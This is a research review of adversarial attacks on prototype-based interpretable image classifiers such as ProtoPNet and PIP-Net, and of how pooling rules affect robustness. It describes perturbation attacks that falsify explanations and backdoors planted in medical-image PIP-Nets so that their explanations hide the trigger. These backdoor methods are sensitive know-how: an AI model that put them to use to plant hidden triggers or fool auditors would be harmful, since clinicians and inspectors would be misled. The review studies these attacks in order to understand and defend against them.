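Two years earlier, in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) changed the explanations of two handwritten-digit classifiers while keeping the predicted class the same. Neither model searches an image for matching regions. They let each pixel change by up to 0.3, where 1 would normally be the distance from black to white. That is nearly ten times the limit in the bird experiment, but digits are almost purely black and white, so they stay legible under much more noise than photographs do.

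One of the models, PrototypeDL, is a forerunner of ProtoPNet, and each of its prototypes represents a whole image. It encodes an image of a digit as one vector and measures the distance from that vector to each of 15 prototype vectors, which a decoder can turn into images of digits. The class scores are weighted sums of these distances. Zheng and colleagues searched for noise that would move an image away from the prototypes of its own class and towards those of other classes, with a penalty for any change in the predicted class.

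In one example, a handwritten 2 starts at distances of 0.23 and 0.34 from the two prototypes of a 2. After the attack, those distances are 1.29 and 1.12, and the nearest prototype is a 0, at 0.94. The model still classifies the image as a 2, but a user who asked why would see that the digit most resembles a 0. Over the whole test set, attacked digits were about as far from the prototypes of their own class as from those of the nearest wrong class. The label can stay the same because it depends on a weighted sum of all 15 distances, and many different sets of distances produce the same label.

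The other model, a self-explaining neural network (SENN), computes a few concept values and a weight for each from the image, then sums the weighted values. The attack made the concept values of a 9 resemble those of a particular 2. Zheng and colleagues repeated this across the test set with 100 target images. The concept values of an attacked digit were often closer to those of a digit from another class than an unaltered digit's are to those of its nearest neighbour in its own class.

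SENN was meant to prevent unstable explanations by requiring that the weights change little when the concept values change little. PrototypeDL meets this requirement because its weights are constants. But the requirement covers only the second stage of the model, and the attack targets the first, where the encoder turns pixels into concepts or distances. Neither model pools matches over a grid, so existential evidence can't be the cause. An attacker can evidently falsify an explanation without it if the encoder is sensitive enough.

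### Changing everything outside the box

Users who see ProtoPNet's boxes may assume that a match depends on the pixels inside the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* by attacking the pixels outside it. For each bird photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew its box, here the smallest rectangle around the top 10 per cent of values in the enlarged similarity map. They then used projected gradient descent to lower that prototype's highest similarity without changing any pixel inside the box.

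The attack can alter up to nine tenths of the picture and change each pixel value by up to 0.4, in 40 steps of 0.01, so it is neither a patch nor really a small perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 0.4 limit is about thirteen times the one Hoffmann and colleagues used. The attack targets the explanation rather than the class, though the class may change as a side effect.

Sacha and colleagues report four measures:

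- The location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap means their shared area divided by the area they cover together.
- The activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity.
- The rank change is the average number of prototypes from other species that overtake it.
- The accuracy change is the number of points by which accuracy falls.

If a match depended only on pixels inside the box, changing the pixels outside it would not affect the prototype's score. A box covers at least a tenth of the picture, or about 71 by 71 pixels if it is square. It can easily contain the 32-pixel square at a cell's position, but not a receptive field that spans the whole image. The results below are for birds, averaged over three training runs. TesNet scores a cell by projecting its vector onto the prototype, whereas ProtoPNet uses the distance between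 the two. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

| Model and encoder | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-16 | 17.9% | 7.0% | 1.2 | 71.0% → 64.9% |
| TesNet, ResNet-34 | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet, VGG-16 | 15.0% | 1.0% | 0.9 | 79.3% → 72.6% |
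| ProtoPool, ResNet-34 | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-34 | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |

So an attacker can weaken ProtoPNet's match at the beak without touching the beak. But the best match lost only about a quarter of its score, even though the attack could alter most of the image. Evidently, distant pixels don't fully control a cell even when its receptive field covers the whole image. This fits the observation by Xiang and colleagues that influence fades quickly away from the centre of the field. A sticker on the branch would cover far fewer pixels than this attack alters but could change them without limit, and we can't tell from the benchmark which difference matters more.

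Replacing ResNet-34 with VGG-16 in ProtoPNet, while keeping the rest of the model the same, cut the activation change from 23.7 to 7.0 per cent and the rank change from 13.5 to 1.2. Sacha and colleagues think VGG's narrower receptive field is the likely reason. That is plausible, but the two encoders differ in many other ways. The predicted class was hardly any more robust with VGG-16. ProtoPNet lost 6 points of accuracy with VGG-16 and 8 with ResNet-34, while TesNet lost slightly more with VGG-16 than with ResNet-34.

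TesNet's scores barely moved. Removing the special loss terms from its training did not make them less stable, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that its similarity function explains the stability. Part of the gap may come from the scale of the similarity scores. If the squared distance between a feature vector and a prototype, both of length one, grows from 0.1 to 0.2, ProtoPNet's similarity falls from 2.4 to 1.8, or 25 per cent, while TesNet's projection falls from 0.95 to 0.90, or 5 per cent. The rank change depends less on scale and still clearly favours TesNet.

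ProtoTree shows the opposite pattern, with a small fall in similarity and the largest loss of accuracy. Perhaps a tree is sensitive to a single weakened match because it can change which branch the image follows, whereas ProtoPNet adds up many matches. Max pooling can't fully explain ProtoTree's result, since how a model uses the pooled scores also seems to matter.

### Training against changes outside the box

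Sacha and colleagues also tried two ways to repair the models, again without changing the pooling rule. One passes each training image through the network twice, masking everything outside the active region the second time, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The other covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise.

For ProtoPNet on birds, the random rectangles alone reduced the activation change from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent. Clean accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.6 per cent, and accuracy after the attack from 68.2 to 77.0. Adding the penalty at its highest setting reduced the activation change to 1.7 per cent, with clean accuracy at 76.5. So, unlike the weakness that Hoffmann and colleagues found, this one could be reduced by training without lowering clean accuracy.

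The benefit of training on random grey rectangles did not extend to photographs of cars, where that method alone barely altered the activation change (28.4 per cent before, 28.3 after). The penalty alone, at its higher settings, cut the change to about 2 per cent, but accuracy after the attack stayed near 78 per cent. Only the two methods together raised that accuracy, to as much as 86.4 per cent. Neither method improved ProtoPool much on birds. The repaired networks were also tested only against the attack that the methods were designed for. Training on random rectangles might help against stickers, but a sticker optimised by an attacker is a much harder test than a random one.

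### Stability under random changes

Recent work has mostly measured how stable prototypes are without an attack. Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on the same ResNet-50 encoder with a 7-by-7 grid. They applied mild changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, plus noise, blur and JPEG compression, all at once. PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable in both location and score, as expected, since it was trained on pairs of altered views. PIP-Net uses max pooling like ProtoPNet, so a network can fire on any matching part and still respond steadily to ordinary disturbances.

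In this test, the location of ProtoPool's best match often moved, while the broader pattern of similarities stayed much the same. This can happen to a maximum whenever two cells have almost equal scores. Suppose a wing prototype scores 3.9 on the left wing and 3.8 on the right. If noise lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the box moves to the right wing, but the pooled score is still 3.9. The maximum never changes by more than the largest change in any cell, but a tiny change can move its location across the picture. This is a real weakness of the rule, but it affects where the explanation points without changing the predicted class.

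Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) ran a rare experiment on the pooling itself with their prototype network, *OPAL*. In OPAL, prototypes compete for each cell through a softmax, as in PIP-Net, and max pooling then takes each prototype's highest share. The researchers added random noise to bird photographs and scored how reliably each prototype stayed on the same annotated body part. PIP-Net scored 89.7 out of 100, OPAL 75.9, ProtoPool 58.4, ProtoPNet 56.7 and ProtoTree 23.2.

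Carretero and colleagues then removed the softmax and replaced the maximum with the mean. Stability fell from 75.9 to 65.1, while accuracy hardly changed (85.6 to 85.0 per cent). If max pooling made prototypes fragile in general, we would expect stability to have risen. But they made both changes at once, so removing the softmax may explain the whole drop. They also trained the second network separately, so its encoder differs too.

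All these scores come from tests with random noise, which is a weak substitute for a deliberate attack. Random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out inside a network, while an attacker picks a combination whose effects add up. So although a low score is a bad sign for security, a high one is only mildly reassuring, and we can't infer from PIP-Net's 89.7 how it would do in the head-on-stomach experiment.

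### The missing patch experiment

No published study appears to have optimised an adversarial patch against a trained ProtoPNet, PIP-Net or similar network, although such patches have been a standard attack on image classifiers since 2017. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) took ten ready-made patches in three sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, and pasted them at every second pixel position on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. There appears to be no comparable test of prototype networks. Baniecki and Biecek's attacks on these networks require access to the model or its training, so they pose a different threat from a patch pasted onto an image.

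The closest substitute is *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, which tests ProtoPNet versions of VGG16 and ResNet20 on 40-by-50-pixel grey images of filled-in or blank ballot bubbles. The attacker tries to make the model predict the wrong class. Four of the eleven attacks limit the number of altered pixels, and at the strictest setting three of those four may change only one. Changing one pixel in 2,000 is a poor model of a sticker, and at that setting none of the three attacks lowered the accuracy of the study's transformer. When such attacks alter more pixels, the pixels need not be adjacent, so they can influence cells all over the grid.

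Small perturbations over the whole image hardly test the difference between max and mean pooling. The mean is harder to raise only while most of the 49 cells keep their scores, and noise over the whole image can change all of them. If it raises every score by t, the maximum and the mean both rise by t. Max pooling may still be somewhat easier to fool, since the attacker can concentrate on whichever cell responds most. But the large difference that makes existential evidence look dangerous appears only when the attacker is confined to a few cells, and nobody has tried such an attack on these networks.

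A patch experiment could also use the network's explanations to show how the attack works. Suppose a sticker on the branch makes the network classify a sparrow as a cardinal. If the winning matches lie in cells under the sticker, the attacker has forged a part in one place, as the existential rule allows. If the boxes stay on the bird and its head now matches a cardinal's, the sticker has changed the features at the head through the encoder's receptive field. The second outcome would be more troubling because the user would see a box around a real head and no sign of tampering.

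### Why success does not identify the cause

The attack success rate counts a flipped prediction as one success whether the noise affected every cell or only one. Suppose some noise raises the pooled score of a cardinal prototype by 3 and the prediction flips. If the encoder raised the similarity by 3 in every cell, averaging would have failed too. If it did so in only one cell, the mean would have risen by only 0.06, and the model might still have predicted sparrow.

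Khan and colleagues used a better study design, though to test a different component. They combined two encoders with three final classifiers, one of which compares the encoded image with whole-image prototypes. One encoder was trained normally, and the other was also penalised when slight noise in the image caused a large change in the feature vector. On handwritten digits, when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.20, all three classifiers almost completely failed with the ordinary encoder. With the steadier encoder, the prototype classifier kept 52.9 per cent accuracy. Changing the encoder therefore made a large difference with the classifier held fixed, but none of the six combinations pools matches over regions.

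The corresponding experiment for existential evidence would freeze a ProtoPNet's encoder and prototypes and change only how it combines the 49 similarities. Swapping the maximum for the mean in a trained network would be unfair on its own, because the final weights were fitted to maxima. Researchers would have to refit those weights for each rule, check that clean accuracy is similar, and then optimise a new attack against each version. An attack designed for the maximum would concentrate on a few cells, so its failure against the mean would be little evidence that the mean is harder to manipulate.

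## Triggers and prototypes planted during training

An attacker who can influence training can choose a pattern and then train the network to respond to it. If the network stored this trigger as one more part, a single match would be enough to make the model fire, but the explanation would show a box around the trigger. To stay hidden, the attacker must make the model rely on evidence other than a stored trigger.

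### Triggers that nobody planted

Some triggers enter the training data by accident, and medical images contain many of them. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) used a public collection of skin photographs in which half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, appear next to a coloured patch used for colour calibration. About 8,500 of the 16,998 benign training images therefore contain a patch, and a lesion beside a patch is always benign. If a network learns to treat the patch as evidence that a lesion is harmless, anyone could make a melanoma look safer to it by placing a patch beside the lesion.

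One matching region raises the benign score whatever the lesion looks like, which is the simple case of the worry about existential evidence. In PIP-Net, the patch can't also lower the malignant score, so it changes the prediction to benign only if it raises the benign score above the malignant one.

The same study found similar prototypes in X-rays. In ankle images, one prototype that counted towards "fracture" stood for casts and splints, which appear in follow-up images that the hospital should have left out of the data. Another, in a public collection of bone X-rays, stood for rotated text and counted towards "normal". The researchers found both by looking at the prototypes, and a user can repair such a model by switching off the unwanted ones.

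A network can learn accidental triggers like these without prototypes or max pooling. Nauta and colleagues cite COVID-19 detectors that relied on arrows and other annotations in chest X-rays. In these X-rays, the prototypes made the problem easier to see.

### A trigger without a location

The patch and the cast are visible because each occupies a region that a box can mark. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a trigger that covers the whole picture. They compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species, out of 200, as JPEG files at 20 per cent quality, which leaves marks that people barely notice. Then they trained three ProtoPNets on the mixed collection. Something similar could happen by accident if the photographs of some species came from a different source.

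The table gives accuracy on the test photographs. The first column is for networks trained without compression, and the last is for networks trained with random compression in all species.

| Encoder | No compression in training or test | 100 species compressed in training and test | Same networks, marks removed from test | Random compression in training, no marks in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
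| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The marks raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, presumably because they narrowed the network's choice to half of the species. Without them, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 45 and 50. The whole loss came from the compressed species, since the other test photographs are identical in both columns. If those species supply half of the test photographs, accuracy on them must have dropped by about 63 to 72 points.

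Nothing in the explanations pointed to the compression. In the published examples, the network gives a high score to the match between a region of a compressed photograph and a similar-looking prototype. Without the compression marks, the same region scores much lower, although a person can hardly see the difference. The scores fell by different factors, so the prototypes that had matched best often no longer ranked highest.

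Max pooling can't be the main cause here, since the marks affect every cell. Random compression during training removed nearly all the accuracy gap without changing the pooling rule. Hoffmann and colleagues still saw some erratic similarity scores afterward, but far fewer. The weakness came from the training data and from an encoder that learned whatever separated the classes.

### Turning PIP-Net's training objective into a backdoor

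A deliberate attacker can combine the two cases by planting a small trigger that is easy to add to an image and keeping the explanation from pointing to it. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, did this to ordinary image classifiers whose explanations come from a separate method. Their "full disguise" attack leaves the explanation unchanged, and their "red herring" attack points the analyst to the wrong features. Baniecki and Biecek applied both attacks to PIP-Net, where the explanation is part of the computation.

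PIP-Net's own training objective supplied most of what they needed. Its alignment term compares the two altered views of each training photograph cell by cell. If z′ and z″ are the lists of shares that a cell divides among the prototypes in the two views, the penalty for that cell is

−log(z′ · z″).

Assigning one prototype to every cell of every image would trivially satisfy the alignment term, so a second term penalises prototypes that don't appear in a batch of images. A classification term rewards the right label.

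The alignment term in effect trains the encoder to ignore whatever differs between the two views. Baniecki and Biecek used the trigger as that difference. They took a trained PIP-Net, kept a reference copy, and trained the original further on pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger. The clean image keeps its label, and the objective rewards the network for keeping that image's cells as they were in the reference copy. The triggered image gets the opposite label. In the disguising attack, its cells should also match the reference copy's cells for the clean image. The red-herring attack drops this last requirement, so the explanation can move to other evidence for the new label.

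This attacker needs the data, the model and control over the last stage of training. But once the backdoor is in place, anyone who knows the trigger can add it to an image to activate the backdoor.

### How often the attacks worked

Baniecki and Biecek attacked PIP-Nets that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal, using three encoders for each task. Each triggered image had one of four small patches in one of its four corners, both chosen at random, which is harder to learn than one patch in a fixed place. An attack succeeded if the trigger changed the predicted class, and the figures are averages over three runs.

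| Images and encoder | Disguising: accuracy before and after | Disguising: success | Red herring: accuracy before and after | Red herring: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 86.3% → 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3% → 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 87.3% → 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0% → 85.8% | 90.5% |
| Skin, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% → 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6% → 87.6% | 97.3% |
| X-ray, ResNet-18 | 81.2% → 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% → 74.8% | 77.9% |
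| X-ray, ResNet-50 | 82.2% → 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2% → 79.5% | 84.5% |
| X-ray, ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% → 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6% → 82.2% | 95.8% |

Disguising attacks lowered clean accuracy by up to 5.3 points, and red herrings by up to 6.4. A hospital that knew what accuracy to expect might notice a drop that large. With ConvNeXt-T on skin lesions, accuracy barely fell, and the attacks on that encoder were also the most successful. The red herring had the higher success rate in every row of the table, which makes sense because the disguising attack has to change the label while keeping the cells the same.

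These rates count changed labels, whether or not the explanation hid the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek measured the explanations separately, using the distance between the cells of the attacked network and those of the original. The trigger increased this distance by a factor of about 1.3 in the disguising attacks and 26 in the red herring attacks. So most of the cells stayed in place under the disguise, but we don't know in what share of images a doctor would have seen nothing suspicious.

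### Where the hidden evidence comes from

An attacker can't perfectly disguise a trigger in PIP-Net, because the presence scores alone determine the class. A trigger that changes the label must also change the presence of at least one prototype that matters to a class. Noppel and colleagues didn't have this limit, because their explanations are calculated separately from the prediction.

The change can be small, though. Suppose "benign" leads by 3, and some prototype has a weight of 6 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign". Raising that prototype's presence from 0 to slightly more than 0.5 is enough to reverse the answer. One published example looks much like this. The trigger adds a single plausible prototype, and the prediction changes. Someone could find the difference by comparing the explanations with and without the trigger, but a doctor sees only one of them.

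If the new match appears away from the corner with the trigger, the rule of firing on any matching part can't have produced it alone. The trigger must have changed the features of a distant cell whose receptive field includes that corner, so the box marking the match lies on real skin. A sticker on a branch might affect the cell over a bird's head in the same way.

The success rates also suggest that these triggers don't act as one false part. In Baniecki and Biecek's algorithm, each triggered image gets the opposite of its own label, so the same patch must turn benign into malignant and malignant into benign. A trigger that always fired the same prototype couldn't do this, because it would add a fixed amount to each class score and so shift every image in the same direction. About 52 per cent of the test X-rays are normal and about 70 per cent of the skin images count as malignant, so if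 the predictions are split roughly like the labels, a one-way shift could flip at most about half of the X-rays and 70 per cent of the skin images. All twelve success rates are higher than that, so the encoder must respond to the trigger differently depending on what else is in the image.

Max pooling may still make the disguise easier. The alignment penalty adds up over all cells, while the presence score depends only on the highest-scoring cell. On a grid of 26 by 26 cells, the attacker can leave 675 cells unchanged and switch one to a new prototype. This barely affects the total penalty but can raise the presence score from 0 to 1. If the score were a mean, that cell would add only 1/676 to it, and the attacker would have to change many more cells or make the final weights much larger. Larger weights are possible because the attacker also trains the final layer. This is an inference from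 the form of the objective, and there appears to be no published version of the attack on a PIP-Net with a different pooling rule.

### What an inspection would find

A careful buyer might look through all the prototypes before using the model. One of the backdoored skin models used only 70, so this is feasible. Baniecki and Biecek looked through them and found no sign of the backdoor. PIP-Net shows each prototype through the image patches that match it best, and those patches come from a collection without triggers, so none of them shows the trigger. The calibration charts and casts were visible because they were already in the data.

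Looking at individual predictions works better against a plain backdoor, in which one prototype highlights the trigger. To block this check, the disguising attack has to keep the trigger out of the explanations for both classes, because an analyst who asks why the model did not predict "benign" might otherwise find it there. The attack sometimes failed, either because the label stayed the same or because the explanation showed the trigger as a reason for the new label. Baniecki and Biecek report that failures were limited to a particular corner or to a particular patch among the four used. An auditor who tested the right combination could catch the backdoor, but would first need to know or guess the trigger.

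The third safeguard is abstention, which Nauta and colleagues intended for images without familiar parts. When Baniecki and Biecek gave the skin and X-ray models photographs of birds, the models never abstained. The models also classified about 65 per cent of the photographs as the kind of image they had been trained on, even at thresholds chosen to favour rejection.

The existential rule could be part of the reason. The model abstains only if no relevant prototype is present in any of its 676 cells, and a single cell that gives more than a tenth of its share to such a prototype prevents abstention. The model can assign a strange cell to a prototype with no weight for any class, but to abstain it has to do so in every cell. Even reliable abstention would not stop the backdoor, because a triggered skin photograph still contains plenty of familiar skin.

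### No ordinary network for comparison

Baniecki and Biecek did not poison an ordinary network in the same way, so their success rates can't show whether PIP-Net is easier to backdoor than its encoder would be on its own. They conclude that their results are evidence against praising interpretable networks over opaque ones where security is critical. The experiments support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that interpretable networks are worse.

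The attacks by Noppel and colleagues are the nearest substitute. They used an ordinary ResNet and small photographs of everyday objects, with a white square as the trigger. The trigger worked on nearly every image and clean accuracy hardly changed, whether the explanation stayed the same or pointed elsewhere. A defence that searches explanations for triggers caught a plain backdoor almost perfectly but did only somewhat better than guessing against the disguised one. A disguised backdoor therefore doesn't require existential evidence. The attacks succeeded more often than those on PIP-Net, but the images, triggers and networks all differ, so this doesn't mean that PIP-Net resists better.

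*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes a matched comparison, but for a different kind of interpretable model. In this neuro-symbolic model, a network recognises concepts and a fixed logic program works out the answer from them. In one task, the network reads a handwritten digit and the program adds it to a second number that the attacker can't change. The ordinary network used for comparison had the same encoder, data and training, but learned its own final layer. The attacker put a trigger on 10 per cent of the training images and labelled those images with an answer of their choice.

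With a small patch as the trigger and 13 as the chosen sum, the attack succeeded on 99.9 per cent of images against the ordinary network and 10.1 per cent against the neuro-symbolic one. The second rate is low because, if the trigger makes the network read a 6, the sum is 13 only when the other number is 7, which happens about one time in ten. When the program multiplied the numbers and the attacker wanted 0, the attack succeeded on 99.9 per cent of images against both models, because a digit read as 0 makes every product 0. No two single digits multiply to 13, and the success rate for that target was zero.

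So the part of the model after the encoder can block a planted behaviour if it makes the attacker's chosen answer unreachable from most inputs. Corallo and colleagues found only limited protection when any wrong answer would satisfy the attacker. The final layer of a prototype network has no comparable constraint, since enough falsely detected parts can produce any class that has prototypes. A prototype network is therefore unlikely to get the same protection, although only a matched experiment could settle this.

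A suitable experiment would plant the same triggers in three networks with the same encoder: a standard PIP-Net, a PIP-Net that averages over its cells, and an ordinary classifier. If the disguise were much harder to achieve in the averaging PIP-Net than in the standard one, at the same clean accuracy, the rule of firing on any matching part would be partly responsible for the vulnerability.

### Replacing the prototypes themselves

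Baniecki and Biecek also attacked the pictures that a prototype network shows to explain its predictions, without trying to make those predictions wrong. They targeted prototype projection, which ties each stored vector to a region of a real training image. They projected the prototypes of ProtoViTs trained on birds onto photographs of cars.

ProtoViT requires each prototype to come from an image of its own class, so in the simple version of this attack, the attacker assigns cars to bird species at random and runs the normal projection step. This lowers accuracy by 9 to 16 points. In the better version, the attacker searches the entire car collection for the regions whose features are closest to each bird prototype, stores those features instead, and retrains the final layer to suit them. The researchers repeated both versions with 13 kinds of birds outside the 200 species. The table shows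 accuracy on bird photographs.

| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Unfamiliar birds, after search | Cars, simple version | Cars, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, ProtoViT classified birds at 85.7 per cent accuracy using car prototypes, down from 87.2 per cent. Car prototypes worked as well as prototypes of unfamiliar birds for this encoder, perhaps because the car collection had 8,144 images to search and the bird collection only 2,044.

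Some of the matches look somewhat plausible. One prototype connects black wings with black car doors, and another connects orange birds with orange cars. In the explanation for a least auklet, a small seabird, the strongest evidence is that its eye resembles a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to look for a resemblance once a model's explanation indicates one. They also note that the swap may be hard to notice if users see only small patches. That seems more likely with the unfamiliar birds than with the cars.

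The high accuracy has two possible explanations. The encoder may place some car parts very close to bird parts, as Hoffmann and colleagues would predict. Or the exact prototypes may matter little, because a final layer with 2,000 similarities can learn to separate the species from almost any set of reference points. The search improved accuracy by 9 points on average over the simple version, so closeness seems to matter. But retraining the final layer also recovered some of the lost accuracy, and Baniecki and Biecek did not test random vectors, which would show how accurate the network can be without meaningful prototypes.

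On either reading, the existential rule has little to do with the attack, since an average of similarities to car parts could be just as informative as a maximum. The attack changes what the stored vectors stand for, which breaks the link between picture and vector that the explanation depends on.

The attack needs a projection step, so it applies to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and ProtoViT. PIP-Net has no stored vectors to replace, and Schlinge and colleagues explain that its training makes projection unnecessary. Someone who controlled the collection PIP-Net draws its example patches from could still choose misleading patches, but this would change only what is displayed. BagNet and concept bottleneck models have no prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek expected a bottleneck model's named concepts to make a backdoor easier to spot as well, but they did not test this.

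## How models without existential evidence fare under attack

Prototype networks do badly under attack, but so do most image classifiers. To show that firing on any matching part makes them easier to manipulate, we need a similar model that lacks this rule and fails less often. The most direct test is to keep the network and change only its pooling. Several research groups have done this with ordinary classifiers, whose cells hold general features instead of similarities to stored parts.

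### Changing the last pooling step

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, trained pairs of networks in which one takes the mean of each feature over the final grid of cells and the other takes the maximum. In both, a classifier then computes the class scores from these values. The maximum version is fairly close to PIP-Net, which also keeps the highest value of each feature but adds a softmax, a ban on negative weights and training on paired views.

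Xu and colleagues used images from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. All the networks went through adversarial training. They attacked the networks using projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, the same budget Hoffmann and colleagues used on ProtoPNet. Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the final grid by changing how far the filters of a ResNet18 move between neighbouring positions.

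| Final grid | Mean: clean accuracy | Mean: under attack | Maximum: clean accuracy | Maximum: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 78.5% | 49.1% | 79.4% | 47.3% |
| 4 by 4 (standard) | 82.6% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 53.3% |
| 8 by 8 | 84.1% | 55.4% | 81.1% | 52.9% |
| 16 by 16 | 82.7% | 55.0% | 78.6% | 50.2% |

The mean did better under attack on every grid, by only 0.2 points on the standard grid, 2.5 points with 64 cells and 4.8 points with 256 cells.

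Part of this gap comes from differences in clean accuracy. On the two finest grids, clean accuracy is 3 to 4 points lower with the maximum than with the mean, and a network that misclassifies a picture without an attack will rarely get it right under one. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. On the 8-by-8 grid, this share is 65.8 per cent with the mean and 65.2 per cent with the maximum. The maximum is slightly ahead on the standard grid, while the mean still leads by almost 3 points on both the coarsest and the finest grid.

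ProtoPNet's 7-by-7 grid is closest in size to the 8-by-8 one, where the rule hardly matters by this measure. PIP-Net's grids are finer than any in the table. From the standard grid upwards, the trend favours the mean, which suggests that PIP-Net's use of the maximum may make it easier to manipulate, although its softmax and paired views might change that.

A small vision transformer showed the same pattern. With 16 tokens, accuracy under attack was 34.2 per cent for the mean and 33.0 for the maximum. When Xu and colleagues halved the width of the squares, which gives 64 tokens, the figures were 36.1 and 32.0. The gap in clean accuracy was again about 4 points.

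Each network in these pairs learned its own encoder, so the gaps combine the rule's direct effect with its effect on what the encoder learns. A designer choosing between the rules cares about the combined effect, but we can't tell from it whether the rule itself or the learned encoder is at fault.

### One frozen encoder, several pooling rules

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) matched their models more closely in *Pool Me Wisely*. In their vision experiments, they kept a pretrained transformer fixed and trained only the parts that follow it, so every pooling rule received the same tokens. A similar design would settle the question for prototype networks.

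The weak point of the experiment is its attack, the fast gradient sign method, which calculates only once which way to move each pixel to increase the model's error, then takes a single step of the full allowed size. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token.

| Images and budget | Mean | Maximum | Sum | Attention |
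|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 18.9% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.2% | 26.0% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 3/255 | 32.4% | 31.8% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 41.4% | 38.1% | 20.7% | 32.9% |

(The study's own table lists the larger budget as 8/255, while its text mentions 2/255.)

The maximum did slightly worse than the mean in the first row and better in the other three. These results don't show that the maximum is safer, because the column for the sum can't be right as a measure of robustness. The sum of the tokens is their mean multiplied by their number, so a final layer with smaller weights makes the sum rule equivalent to the mean rule. Yet the sum looks far more robust, and a larger budget made almost no difference to it.

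The sum probably produces class scores so large that the model becomes nearly certain of its answers. The gradient then shrinks to almost nothing, and the attack has no useful direction to follow. A stronger attack might well succeed where this one failed. The same effect could make the maximum seem somewhat more robust than it is, since the largest value of a feature is never below its mean.

Ennadir and colleagues also derive upper bounds on how much each rule can magnify a small change in the input. For n tokens of length d, the bound is proportional to 1/√n for the mean and to √min(n, d) for the maximum. An image 224 pixels wide usually gives 196 tokens, each of length greater than 196, so the bound for the maximum is 196 times the bound for the mean. The attack's success rates on the two rules don't differ by nearly that much. The attack didn't come near the worst case that the bounds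 describe, and the bounds are too loose to rank the two rules in practice.

With a frozen encoder, a small transformer reached 71.5 per cent clean accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species using the mean, but 56.8 per cent using the maximum. An encoder trained for one pooling rule evidently doesn't suit every other rule. In a ProtoPNet, the mean would probably be at a disadvantage, because the encoder learned its features under max pooling. Refitting the last layer might not be enough to make that comparison fair.

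### Pooling between the layers

Many networks also pool between layers to shrink the grid, often by keeping the largest of four neighbouring values. Studies of this step are less relevant here, because the maximum of four neighbours detects a feature near one place rather than anywhere in the picture.

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked which layers of a digit classifier do the most damage under attack. For each layer, they trained a generator that turns the layer's output back into a picture of a digit, keeping the features that the classifier still uses. They gave this picture to the classifier and counted the drop in accuracy from one layer to the next as that layer's contribution to the damage.

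In a normally trained network, the first layer, which has no pooling, accounted for a drop of 47 points, and the two layers with max pooling accounted for drops of about 26 and 12. The attack also moved the position of the largest value in 41 per cent of cases at the first pooling step and 18 per cent at the second, so features that mattered for the right answer were lost.

The researchers then replaced the maximum with the mean in adversarially trained networks. On digits, accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.6 per cent under a 40-step attack and from 82.0 to 87.5 per cent under a 100-step attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 47.0 to 48.3 per cent for one architecture and from 53.1 to 54.7 per cent for another.

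These gains are consistent but small compared with the effect of adversarial training. With max pooling throughout, the digit classifier got 3.5 per cent of the attacked digits right after normal training and 89.5 per cent after adversarial training, measured through the generated pictures. After adversarial training, each of the two max-pooling layers lowered accuracy by only about one point. Hoffmann and colleagues also removed most of ProtoPNet's weakness without changing the pooling.

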